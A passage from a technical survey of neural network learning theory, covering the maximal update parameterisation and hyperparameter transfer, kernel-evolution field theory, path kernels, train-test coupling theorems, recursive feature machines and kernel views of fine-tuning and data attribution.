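The theorem applies to the infinite-width limit, and a finite network can be far from it. With r = 0.1, the features of a network of width 10,000 would change by about 0.4 times their initial size, although the infinite network has a fixed kernel. The proof also assumes that the response function is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, and that training time does not grow with the width. A linear network in which only the first layer trains falls into both categories, because its features can change while its kernel stays fixed.

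A kernel equation with added higher-order terms, as in the second-order models discussed earlier, therefore cannot describe any infinite-width limit in this class.

The theorem also settles part of the forum dispute about transfer. If engineers replace the last layer after pretraining, pretraining in the kernel regime is no better than random initialisation, even if they then fine-tune every layer. If they keep the last layer, the theorem allows for some transfer, which was John Wentworth's point. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to optimisers such as Adam, where the kernel regime's counterpart is a nonlinear one called the operator regime. Pretraining is useless there too, so replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, as Sernau proposed, does not restore transfer.

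Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly on two tasks that depend on learned features: Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples each. On both tasks, the infinite network outperformed the kernels and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. The representations of American cities and states looked random after kernel training but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit. Yang and Hu could calculate the limit exactly because they used linear networks with one hidden layer, which at infinite width behave like a small network whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs.

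### The maximal-update rule

Many choices have r = 0, and some of them leave particular layers frozen. Yang and Hu proved that only one, up to equivalent ways of writing it, lets every layer move as much as it can without causing a blow-up. They called it the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

A network with one hidden linear layer and a single input number shows the problem with the standard parameterisation. Its output is f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x, where each u starts at a size of 1 and each v at a size of 1/√n. One gradient step with learning rate 1 adds a multiple of u to v, which changes the output by a multiple of u₁² + … + uₙ². At width 10,000, this sum is about 10,000, so the output blows up. A learning rate of 1/10,000 prevents this, but then each u moves by only about 0.000001.

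Under μP, each v starts at a size of order 1/n, and the learning rates are 1/n for v and n for u. Updates to each layer then change the output by an amount of order 1, and each u also moves by order 1.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives the following rules for general networks, with learning rates relative to a base rate that does not depend on the width n.

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
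|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1/(number of inputs) | n | 1 |
| Between hidden layers | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

The standard parameterisation uses a variance of 1/n in the last row and a learning rate of 1 everywhere. The Adam column follows from the fact that Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron with n incoming weights receives n small changes that mostly point the same way, so each has to be of order 1/n. The number of inputs doesn't grow with the width, so the first layer needs no correction. Transformers also need their attention scores divided by the dimension of the vectors being compared, instead of its square root.

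### Tuning a small model for a large one

Engineers choose the learning rate and other hyperparameters by trial runs. For the largest models, even a few full trial runs are too expensive. If a parameterisation has a sensible infinite-width limit in which every layer learns, the best hyperparameters should approach fixed values as the network widens. Engineers could then find them on a small model and use them for a large one.

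*Tensor Programs V* tested this first on plain networks classifying CIFAR-10. In the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate for width 128 was also the best for width 8,192.

The larger tests used language models. For BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million parameters and copied the best one to the version with 350 million. All the trial runs used about as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The large model's test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an already well-tuned baseline. When the researchers copied settings in the standard parameterisation, training diverged.

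For GPT-3, they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7 per cent as much as pretraining the larger model. The larger model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. This comparison is less controlled because the rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the new model was trained at higher numerical precision to avoid divergence.

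Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer between models, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the model's size. Copying settings between models may therefore work less well when engineers fine-tune on small data sets. The theory justifies copying settings between widths, but only experiments support copying them between depths, batch sizes and training times, and the best initial scale did not transfer well across depth.

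Widening also does no harm under μP, unlike in Jacot's parameterisation. Among four-layer GPT-3 models trained with the same settings at widths from 256 to 32,768, the wider ones did as well as or better than the narrower ones at almost every point in training.

Hyperparameter transfer is the clearest practical success of infinite-width theory, but it uses little of the theory, because it requires knowing which scaling gives a good limit but not computing that limit. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the method is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at widths where the loss is still improving, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. The experiments showed this pattern, but no one could explain why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does.

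### Following the kernels as they change

Predicting what a network in this limit learns requires calculating how its kernel changes. This is hard because the tangent kernel's rate of change depends on the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, whose rate of change depends on the third derivatives, and so on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, call this the closure problem and note that existing theories avoid it by choosing a limit or a simplified model in which this chain of dependencies ends.

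Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, did this for deep networks by describing each layer through averages over its neurons. They divide the network's output by γ₀N, where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. As γ₀ goes to zero, the theory reduces to the fixed tangent kernel. At γ₀ = 1, it gives the same limit as μP.

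For each hidden layer, the theory tracks two main kernels:

- The feature kernel Φ is the average, over the layer's neurons, of a neuron's output on one input at one time multiplied by its output on another input at another time.
- The gradient kernel G is the same average for the signals that come back from the output and tell each neuron which way to change.

Each kernel compares two moments in training, because a neuron's present state depends on all its past updates. The tangent kernel at any time is a sum over the layers of weights, where each term is Φ for the layer below the weights times G for the layer above them. With one hidden layer, the sum has the two parts described earlier, one from the output weights and one from the hidden weights.

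A neuron's total input h for the training example μ at time t then has two parts:

h(μ, t) = random part + γ₀ × (sum over past times s and training examples α of error(α, s) × Φ(μ, t; α, s) × g(α, s))

The random part comes from the initial weights and is Gaussian, with a covariance equal to the feature kernel of the layer below. The second part is what the neuron has learned. An example α contributes more to it if the network's error on α was large, if the layer below represents α similarly to μ, and if the neuron received a strong gradient signal g for α. The full equation has another term because the same initial weights carry signals forwards and gradients backwards. The gradient signal g follows a matching equation.

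The neurons' behaviour depends on the kernels, and the kernels are averages over the neurons. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore solve for both by repeated correction:

1. Guess the kernels for all pairs of examples and times.
2. Draw many random neurons whose Gaussian parts have the covariances the guess implies.
3. Run each neuron's equations through the whole of training.
4. Average over the neurons to get new kernels, and return to step 2 until the kernels stop changing.

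The result is called self-consistent because the final kernels produce neurons that reproduce the same kernels. Linear networks need no random sampling. With one hidden layer and training inputs at right angles to one another, the size of the error, Δ, follows

dΔ/dt = −2√(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) × Δ

where y is the size of the label vector. If γ₀ = 0, the error shrinks at the constant rate of 2, as with a fixed kernel. If γ₀ = 3 and y = 1, the rate starts at 2 and rises to 6.3 as the network learns. The feature kernel grows only in the direction of the labels, by a final factor of 3.2.

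Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the full theory with a network of three hidden layers trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. From a width of about 500, the theory predicted the loss curves, the distribution of the neurons' inputs before and after training, and the kernels of every layer nearly perfectly. They also tested the fixed kernel and the first-order correction to it on a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1. These simpler approximations departed from the network's true loss curve, and only the full theory stayed accurate.

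In the full theory, the leading change in the tangent kernel is proportional to γ₀² times the depth, which is the ratio of depth to width at the scaling Roberts and Yaida use. Their method keeps only this first term, which works when feature learning is weak and fails when it is strong.

The theory predicts that networks of different widths behave alike if γ₀ is the same. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels, trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, had nearly the same loss curves and kernel changes at equal γ₀. This is more realistic than a test on ten images, but it checks only the scaling, because Bordelon and Pehlevan did not compute these networks' curves from the theory.

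### When feature learning changes the exponent

A theory in which the kernel changes during training should explain why networks can have steeper learning curves than fixed kernels. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan addressed part of this question in 2024 by studying how fast the loss falls with training time when every example is new. They used a simplified model with two layers of trained weights on top of fixed features.

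In the kernel regime, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−β), where β is larger for easier targets. With eigenvalues i^(−a) and squared target coefficients i^(−b), as in the earlier power-law example, β is (b − 1)/a. "How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws" found that feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged if β is above 1. If β is below 1, feature learning raises the exponent to 2β/(1 + β), which is nearly double for the hardest targets.

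With a = 2 and b = 1.5, β is 0.25, and feature learning raises the exponent to 0.4. Halving the loss then takes 5.7 times as many steps, compared with 16 times for the kernel. A rough calculation explains the gain. Fitting the first k patterns of this target requires weights whose size grows as k^0.75. When two layers share this growth, the kernel grows by the same factor. Pattern k has an eigenvalue of k^(−2), so a fixed kernel learns it after a time of order k², while the growing kernel takes a time of order k^1.25. For an easy target, the required weights stay bounded however many patterns the network fits, so learning speeds up by at most a constant factor.

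This agrees with the shorter training times that Karkada and colleagues measured outside the kernel regime. It explains less about the gap between networks and kernels on dogs and horses, because those networks saw the same images many times and the exponent was for training set size. When each example is used only once, the number of steps determines the number of examples, so the gain applies to data as well as time.

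### Kernels that adapt to the data

The final result of feature learning can itself be a kernel method. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, show this for networks trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight at a rate λ. Suppose that doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^q, as it does for ReLU networks without added constants. Weight decay then shrinks the output at the rate qλ, and for squared loss the outputs on the training examples follow

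df/dt = K(y − f) − qλf

The outputs stop changing when the two terms balance. Solving for f then gives kernel regression with ridge parameter qλ, using the tangent kernel K at the end of training. This kernel depends on the labels because the features have adapted to them.

Weight decay is essential for a trained network's predictions to match regression with its final kernel, because it erases the random part that each neuron inherits from its initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues trained a network of width 5,000 on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and its predictions closely matched this regression only when they used weight decay. In the pure kernel regime at infinite width, weight decay drives both the network's kernel and its output to zero. Sufficiently strong feature learning prevents this collapse.

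They also derived a second kernel, for training that is run with added random noise until it reaches equilibrium. Such training is equivalent to Bayesian inference, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the data and how large they are. The second kernel is the feature kernel of the last hidden layer, found by solving an optimisation problem over the kernels of all the layers.

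In telling aeroplanes from cars, both adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed kernel when the training set was large enough. Over a range of small training sets, the fixed kernel did better because the adaptive kernels overfitted. This agrees with the crossing learning curves that others had measured. It fits less well with Petrini's finding that feature learning made fully connected networks worse than their kernels on images. Lauditi and colleagues used moderate feature learning (γ₀ = 0.3), weight decay and only two classes. Any of these might explain the difference, but no one has tested which does.

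The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. For a network with five hidden layers and 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started their solver from the trained network's kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, so they are a stable solution of the equations. But this did not test whether the theory could predict the kernels from the data alone.

### The cost of a moving kernel

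Bordelon and Pehlevan's method tracks every pair of training examples at every pair of time steps, so with P examples and T steps it stores (PT)² numbers for each kernel and takes time proportional to (PT)³. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, each kernel has 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, compared with 2.5 × 10⁹ for a fixed kernel. The method takes less computation than training a network only if the network's width is much larger than PT. The theory can therefore explain small experiments in detail, but it cannot replace large ones.

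It also leaves out the noise from random batches. Zhang, Wu and their co-authors argue that this noise pushes the tangent kernel to learn smooth patterns fastest, an effect that disappears when training has no noise. Their derivation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which ordinary batches don't produce.

### When width and data grow together

The field theory keeps the number of training examples fixed while the width goes to infinity, but in practice the examples usually far outnumber the neurons in a layer. A layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10 has about 100 images per neuron, and language models a few thousand neurons wide train on billions of words. This mismatch matters less if every example is new, because in the result of Mei and colleagues the width then only has to exceed the number of parameters per neuron. It matters more if a network fits a fixed training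 set exactly.

One response is to let the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. Ariosto argues for this limit because the two numbers are usually comparable in practice, though the width is smaller in the examples above. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, used this limit to explain why finite convolutional networks often perform better than their infinite-width kernels, while fully connected ones usually perform worse.

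One study of Bayesian networks with one hidden layer and an output divided by the square root of the width found that, for fully connected networks, finite width only multiplies the kernel by a single number, which depends on the data. Changing the assumed variance of the output weights has the same effect. A well-tuned infinite-width kernel can therefore do at least as well as any finite network of this type.

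A convolutional network's kernel is built from comparisons between patches of two images. With infinitely many channels, each patch of one image is compared only with the patch at the same position in the other, and all positions count equally. When the number of channels is proportional to the number of examples, the data determine a separate weight for every pair of positions. Images of 28 by 28 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 have four positions, so the weights form a four-by-four table instead of a single number. The network can then emphasise the parts of the image that matter for the task. This effect disappears if each position has its own filters instead of shared ones.

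The calculation matches what Lee and colleagues measured for both kinds of network, but it relies on an approximation justified only informally. Aiudi and colleagues warn that ordinary training may behave differently from Bayesian sampling, and that other forms of feature learning may appear when the number of examples approaches the number of parameters.

Their conclusion about fully connected networks also depends on the output scale. Lauditi and colleagues divided the output by the width and let the width go to infinity first. They found that a fully connected network's predictions differed clearly from those of the fixed kernel. The two results concern different limits, so both can be right. Neither limit covers a deep network with the 1/N scaling, trained by gradient descent on far more examples than each layer has neurons.

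## Kernels computed from trained networks

Researchers can measure the tangent kernel of any network at any moment of training, even where no infinite-width theory covers it. The equation for the training outputs,

df/dt = −K(t)(f − y)

holds at every width if the steps are very small and the loss is half the summed squared errors. Great width only keeps K(t) constant. A middle position in the dispute is therefore to keep the equation and let the kernel change, or to take the kernel from the network after training. Lauditi and colleagues did this inside an infinite-width theory. Others measure the kernel on a real training run, or use the labels to adapt a kernel that never belonged to a network.

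### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up this equation over a whole training run. For any differentiable model and loss, the final output at x is

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) L′ᵢ(t) dt

Here f₀ is the initial output, Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t, and L′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For squared error, L′ᵢ is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

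Domingos defined the path kernel as the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over training. He then rewrote the formula as the initial output plus a sum of path-kernel similarities with weights aᵢ. Each aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, with moments of high similarity counting for more. In this form, a trained network looks like kernel regression.

The resemblance is incomplete because, as Domingos notes, the weights aᵢ depend on x. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and the output on one example is too low by 4 during the first unit and by 1 during the second. Query A has similarity 1 to the example during the first unit and 0 during the second, while query B has similarity 0 and then 1. The path kernel is 1 for both queries, yet the example adds 4 to the prediction at A and 1 at B. In kernel regression, an example contributes equally to the predictions at any two queries that are equally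 similar to it.

The path kernel also keeps growing after the network has fitted its data and stopped changing, because the tangent kernel of a fitted network is not zero. The weights on the training examples shrink to compensate. After very long training, the path kernel is close to the final tangent kernel multiplied by the training time.

Domingos concluded from the formula that deep networks do not discover new representations of the data. Instead, they rely on predefined features, the gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent only selects among them. But these gradients depend on the parameters, and training sets the parameters using the labels. One could equally say that a hidden neuron only selects from the predefined family of functions a neuron can compute. A network can learn x₁⁴ from fewer examples than a fixed kernel because its measure of similarity adapts to the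 labels, and the similarity in Domingos's formula does adapt.

The formula holds for every differentiable model trained in small steps, whether or not the model predicts well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on true labels and again on random ones, which it memorised. The formula held in both runs, though only approximately because the steps were finite. The runs differed in how the kernel changed and which errors remained at each moment, both of which the formula takes as given.

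Domingos also used the result to explain why networks fail on inputs far from their training data, since common kernel methods also fail there. The Laplacian kernel in the two-example regression predicted almost zero at the input 10. But gradient similarity need not fall with distance. The path kernel of a linear model is the inner product of the inputs, and the model's predictions follow a straight line however far the input is from the training data. Adrien Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) and found that networks extrapolated perfectly on simple tasks and failed on harder ones.

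### Finite steps and real optimisers

Domingos's derivation assumes infinitely small steps. If f = w² and a step takes w from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21, but the slope at the start of the step, 2, predicts a rise of 0.20. The average slope along the step, 2.1, gives the right answer. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses this correction. It takes the gradient for training examples at the start of each step, because that gradient determines the parameter update, and averages the gradient for queries along the step. The trained model then exactly equals a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step.

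Merging them into one kernel machine requires each example's weight to stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues do this for classification by treating the network's log-probabilities as its outputs. The cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope with respect to that output is always −1. The factor that shrinks as the network grows confident is now part of the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as that probability approaches 1. The method also requires the network's weights at every training step and the same initial output for every input, which they get by setting the last layer's weights to zero. They computed the kernel to machine precision for small convolutional networks. Their kernel machine is exact, while the one in Domingos's title is approximate, but the kernel is available only after training.

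*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the formula to the optimisers engineers use. For stochastic gradient descent, the formula holds for the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate η. For Adam, the error is of order √η. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, so an example's error at one moment also affects later predictions, with a strength that decays exponentially. Adam changes the similarity because it gives less weight to parameters with large or noisy gradients. The proofs require smooth networks, so they do not strictly cover ReLU networks.

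Guo and colleagues also connect the formula to test error. They prove that when training stalls, the remaining error lies close to the kernel's null space, the set of error patterns that no small change of the parameters can reduce. Their proof assumes the loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so it describes training with unlimited data, where training error and test error are the same. On a finite training set, training stalls once the network has fitted the training labels, even if it still makes errors on other inputs.

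### Signal channel and reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use the moving kernel to separate the training errors that can affect new predictions from those that cannot. They use two tables of similarities, one between pairs of training inputs and one between test inputs and training inputs. Both tables depend on the gradients at the training inputs, so a combination of training errors that does not move the parameters changes neither the training outputs nor any test output.

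For each combination of errors, Litman and Guo add up the loss that training removed along it over the whole run. Combinations with a total above zero make up the signal channel, and those with a total of zero make up the reservoir.

For example, a reservoir arises when the training set contains the same input twice, once with the label 5 and once with the label 1. All the similarities between the two examples are equal, so the shared part of the labels, (3, 3), has a positive eigenvalue and the opposed part, (2, −2), has the eigenvalue zero. The network learns to output 3, and errors of 2 and −2 remain permanently. These errors push every parameter equally in opposite directions, so they have no effect on any prediction. Litman and Guo prove that this holds for every test set, however much the kernel changes, provided the output is a smooth function of the parameters.

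In the strict sense, though, the reservoir is empty for many of the networks that raised the puzzle of memorisation. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training examples is positive at any time during training, every combination of training errors contributes to some reduction in the loss, so none belongs to the reservoir. Theorems guarantee a positive smallest eigenvalue at initialisation for wide networks with distinct inputs. A network that has fitted a wrong label exactly has moved its output on that example to the label, so none of that label's noise can still be in the reservoir.

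Litman and Guo therefore extend the idea to directions with eigenvalues close to zero, along which error shrinks very slowly. These directions have little effect on test predictions as long as training leaves them unfitted. If the model fits noise along them, the effect can be large, as at the double-descent peak in kernel regression.

They propose a second mechanism, based on random batches, for noise inside the signal channel. When a pattern is present in the whole population, gradients from different batches push in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Gradients that reflect accidents of single examples point in varying directions and partly cancel. After 10,000 equal steps, movement in a constant direction covers 10,000 step lengths, while a random walk covers about 100.

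The cancellation is incomplete on a training set of n examples, because chance features of the set also produce a consistent push of relative size about 1/√n. Litman and Guo prove a bound that includes this push, which accumulates in proportion to training time, so a network trained for a long time on a small, repeatedly used data set can still memorise noise. The bound assumes that replacing a training example changes the gradient very little.

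### The train-test coupling theorem

Their central theorem concerns training with squared loss. Over any stretch of training,

change in test outputs = A × (change in training outputs)

where A is a matrix computed from both tables of similarities along the run. The kernel may change by any amount. If it stays fixed, A is the matrix of kernel regression. In the two-example regression from the beginning, A at the new input 2 is (0, ½). Multiplying by the training outputs 5 and 1 gives 0.5, the same prediction as before.

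To check the theorem, Litman and Guo computed A for a trained network, applied it to the observed changes in the training outputs, and compared the result with the true changes in the test outputs. The correlation was 0.991 and the relative error 0.165. During the run, the kernel's distance from its initial value peaked at 4.8 times the initial kernel's size and settled at 2.4 times. The network was therefore far outside the kernel regime, where this ratio stays close to zero. Litman and Guo say that the relation is exact, which is true for continuous training. The error presumably comes from finite training steps and the numerical approximation of A.

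However, calculating A requires the gradients at the test inputs throughout training, and anyone who has those also has the trained network and can run it on the test inputs. The check confirms that the algebra and the computation are right, but it does not predict test outputs from information about training.

Another of their theorems shows that no such forecast is possible without further assumptions. One can add to any network a term that is zero at every training input for all parameter values but depends on the parameters at one chosen test input. Throughout training, the original and modified networks match in everything observable on the training inputs, including outputs, losses and kernel, but their predictions at the test input change by different amounts.

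Ruling out such cases requires some property of the network, and Litman and Guo use smoothness. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d and the network can be differentiated m times with respect to its input, the part of the test outputs not determined by the training outputs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(m/d − ½)), where n is the number of training examples. With d = 20 and m = 12, the power is −0.1, so halving this bound takes 1,024 times as much data. They concede that the bound is useful only if m is much larger than d.

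A is also specific to one training run. The theorem holds for any starting errors as long as the sequence of kernels stays the same, but in the feature-learning regime, different labels would produce different kernels. So we can't use A from a run on true labels to calculate what the same network would do after training on random labels. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations calculate the sequence of kernels from the initial weight distribution and the data, so they can predict training in a way this theorem can't, though only for very wide networks and small data sets.

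One part of Litman and Guo's theory predicts the effect of a training step before it is taken. Within a batch of b examples, they treat each example in turn as a test case for the step that the other b − 1 would cause. If the network has not yet trained on the batch, averaging over the examples gives an unbiased estimate of how much a step lowers the true error. Updating only the parameters whose squared average gradient exceeds 1/(b − 1) times the variance of their gradient across the batch maximises this estimate. For a batch of 65, the size of the average gradient has to exceed one eighth of the standard deviation.

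They added the rule to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and tested it where ordinary training overfits or memorises first:

- On division modulo 97, a standard test of grokking, a small transformer reached 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, against 29,450 for plain AdamW.
- They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers, 30 per cent of which had the two swapped. It then ranked 64.1 per cent of clean pairs correctly, against 56.6 per cent.

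These gains are evidence for the rule, but less direct evidence for the account of the signal channel and reservoir, because a filter for noisy gradients might help for reasons unrelated to the tangent kernel. The estimate also becomes biased once training reuses its examples.

### A bound from the trained features

Measurements made after training can still support a guarantee. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the generalisation gap with a number they call the effective dimension. For a model that is linear in its parameters, it is

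d_eff = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²

where the μⱼ are eigenvalues of the tangent kernel on the training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. This is the sum of squared scores from the learning-curve equations, with λ in place of κ. A network adds a correction for the curvature of its outputs, and its eigenvalues come from the trained parameters.

With λ = 0.01, the earlier kernel, which has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, has an effective dimension of about 26. If training concentrates the kernel so that five eigenvalues are 1 and the other 96 are 0.0001, the effective dimension falls to about 4.9.

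Kharel and colleagues prove that when one training label is redrawn, the average squared change in the fitted predictions is at most 4σ²d_eff/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and d_eff is averaged over that noise. If this change is small, so is the expected gap between training error and error on new labels for the same training inputs. The theorem does not cover new inputs. It assumes that the learning rule reaches a proper local minimum and that its predictions respond smoothly to changes in the labels.

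In their experiments, on artificial data and standard regression benchmarks, training did compress the gradients, and the bound followed the measured gaps. They leave open why gradient descent compresses the gradients. For ReLU networks, knowing how many distinct patterns of active neurons the data produce would help, but Kharel and colleagues call controlling that number a major open problem.

### Adapting the kernel without a network

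The tangent kernel uses slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. Slopes with respect to the inputs show which input numbers the prediction depends on. The average gradient outer product, G, is a matrix built from these input slopes. Its entry for input numbers u and v is the product of the slopes with respect to u and v, averaged over the training examples.

Suppose there are 100 independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and f(x) = x₁x₂. The slope of f is x₂ with respect to x₁, x₁ with respect to x₂, and 0 with respect to every other input. G therefore has 1 in its first two diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else.

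Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues compared this matrix, G, with a trained network's weights in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; revised version published in 2024). If W holds the weights of one layer, the matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer amplifies each input and each pair of inputs. Their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, is that in a trained network WᵀW is nearly proportional to G, computed with respect to that layer's inputs. In the first layer, the correlation between the two matrices exceeded 0.97 on a variety of classification tasks. It was higher in settings where features change, such as networks of finite width or with very small initial weights.

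Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If the network is f(x) = g(Wx), then G = WᵀCW, where C is the average outer product of the gradients of g. G can therefore contain only directions to which W gives some weight. G and WᵀW are proportional if C is a multiple of the identity. The ansatz amounts to the claim that C distorts this match very little, which no general theorem guarantees.

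Enric Boix-Adserà, Belkin and colleagues proved a related equation in 2025 that is exact for networks trained to convergence with weight decay. At that point the decay balances the gradient of the loss, so that

WᵀW = −(1/(λn)) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, xᵢ is the layer's input and λ is the strength of the decay. The right-hand side pairs each input with the slope of the loss, whereas G pairs the slopes of the output with one another. The ansatz remains an observed regularity, and this equation explains part of why WᵀW should depend on input gradients at all.

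G requires only a differentiable predictor, so it exists for kernel regression too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built an algorithm on this, the recursive feature machine:

1. Set a matrix M to the identity.
2. Fit kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)).
3. Compute G for the fitted predictor and make it the new M.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a few rounds.

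Suppose similarity halves with every unit of distance and the label depends only on the first of two inputs. The points (0, 0) and (0, 3) should share a label, but their similarity is only ⅛. If the first fit leads to an M with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, their distance drops from 3 to 0.3 and their similarity rises to 0.81. Each training example then affects predictions for points much farther away along the second input, which is irrelevant to the label.

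Each round is an ordinary kernel fit, with no network or gradient descent. But the kernel depends on the labels through M, so the lower bounds for rotation-symmetric kernels do not apply to the loop as a whole. The loop has to start from what the first fit, with its unadapted kernel, picks up about the relevant directions.

### How well the adapted kernels do

Recursive feature machines suit tables of mixed measurements, such as medical records or house prices, because a few columns often matter far more than the rest. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), they have reached state-of-the-art results on tabular benchmarks and closed the gap with neural networks on certain vision tasks.

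A 2025 extension called xRFM, from Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues, makes the method practical for large data sets. It splits the data with a decision tree and fits a separate machine in each branch, which also lets each branch emphasise different columns. In a comparison with 31 other methods, including gradient-boosted decision trees (the usual choice for tabular data), xRFM had the best overall results on 100 regression data sets and was competitive with the best methods on 200 classification data sets.

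The method also reproduces grokking, the delayed generalisation that many had attributed to neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) tested the method on arithmetic modulo a prime number, a task on which networks often grok. Kernel regression fits its training examples exactly in every round, so training error was zero from the start. Test accuracy began near zero but rose to 100 per cent over later rounds, as M acquired a pattern in which each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. Networks that solve the same task develop the same pattern. Grokking therefore requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent, though here it did require the features to change.

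A gap remains between the algorithm and networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted training data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to close it. Another limit is that a single matrix M can only stretch and mix the inputs. To imitate several layers, *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) uses a deep version of the algorithm. Each layer fits a kernel, multiplies the data by the square root of the resulting M, and passes the result through a random, untrained layer before the next fit. Deep neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier's last layers to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. The deep version imitates this with only learned matrices and random layers, so the collapse does not require backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of gradients.

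### Fine-tuning, attribution and interpretability

In work on current models, the kernel is usually computed from a pretrained network. Malladi and colleagues asked in 2023 why fine-tuning a language model with over a hundred million parameters on a few dozen examples does not lead to overfitting. They extended the tangent kernel to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining.

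Their result also suggests why training only a small set of extra weights can work well. A suitable random restriction of the parameters roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and so the kernel. All the features in this kernel come from pretraining on large amounts of text, as in the paper that used linearisation to explain fine-tuning.

Ren and Sutherland used the same kernel in 2025 to study how one fine-tuning step on one answer changes the probability of another. The effect depends on the error on the first answer and on the tangent-kernel similarity between the two. They used this to explain two known problems. A model fine-tuned on the answer to one question may reuse phrases or facts from that answer when answering a different question. And if training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers goes on too long, the probability of the preferred answers can fall along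 with that of the rejected ones. The explanation relies on the kernel changing slowly during fine-tuning, and the similarities again come from pretraining.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. The path kernel offers an answer in principle, but it requires the gradients from the entire run. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the end of training:

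- It linearises the trained network around its final parameters and compresses each example's gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection.
- It treats these lists as the fixed features of a logistic regression, for which a simple formula estimates the effect of removing one example.
- It averages the estimates over several networks trained separately.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK by training new networks on random subsets of the data and checking whether its scores predicted how the outputs would change. This is a harder test than the one Litman and Guo applied to their theorem, because the new networks played no part in computing the scores. TRAK's predictions correlated with the outcomes, though far from perfectly, on image classifiers and language models, and it used a small fraction of the computation that earlier methods of similar accuracy needed. The network had learned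 all its features, including those for the task itself, before the kernel was computed. The method assumes that removing a few examples would leave those features nearly unchanged, which is plausible for one image among many thousands but less so for a whole class.

The concept-steering work of 2025 applies recursive feature machines to the internal activations of a large model. The researchers train one of these machines to predict from the activations whether a text involves a given concept, and take the leading directions of G as that concept's vector. Adding the vector to the activations steers the model, and measuring the activations along it helps detect unwanted output such as hallucinations. The kernel step only finds directions within activations that the network learned in training.

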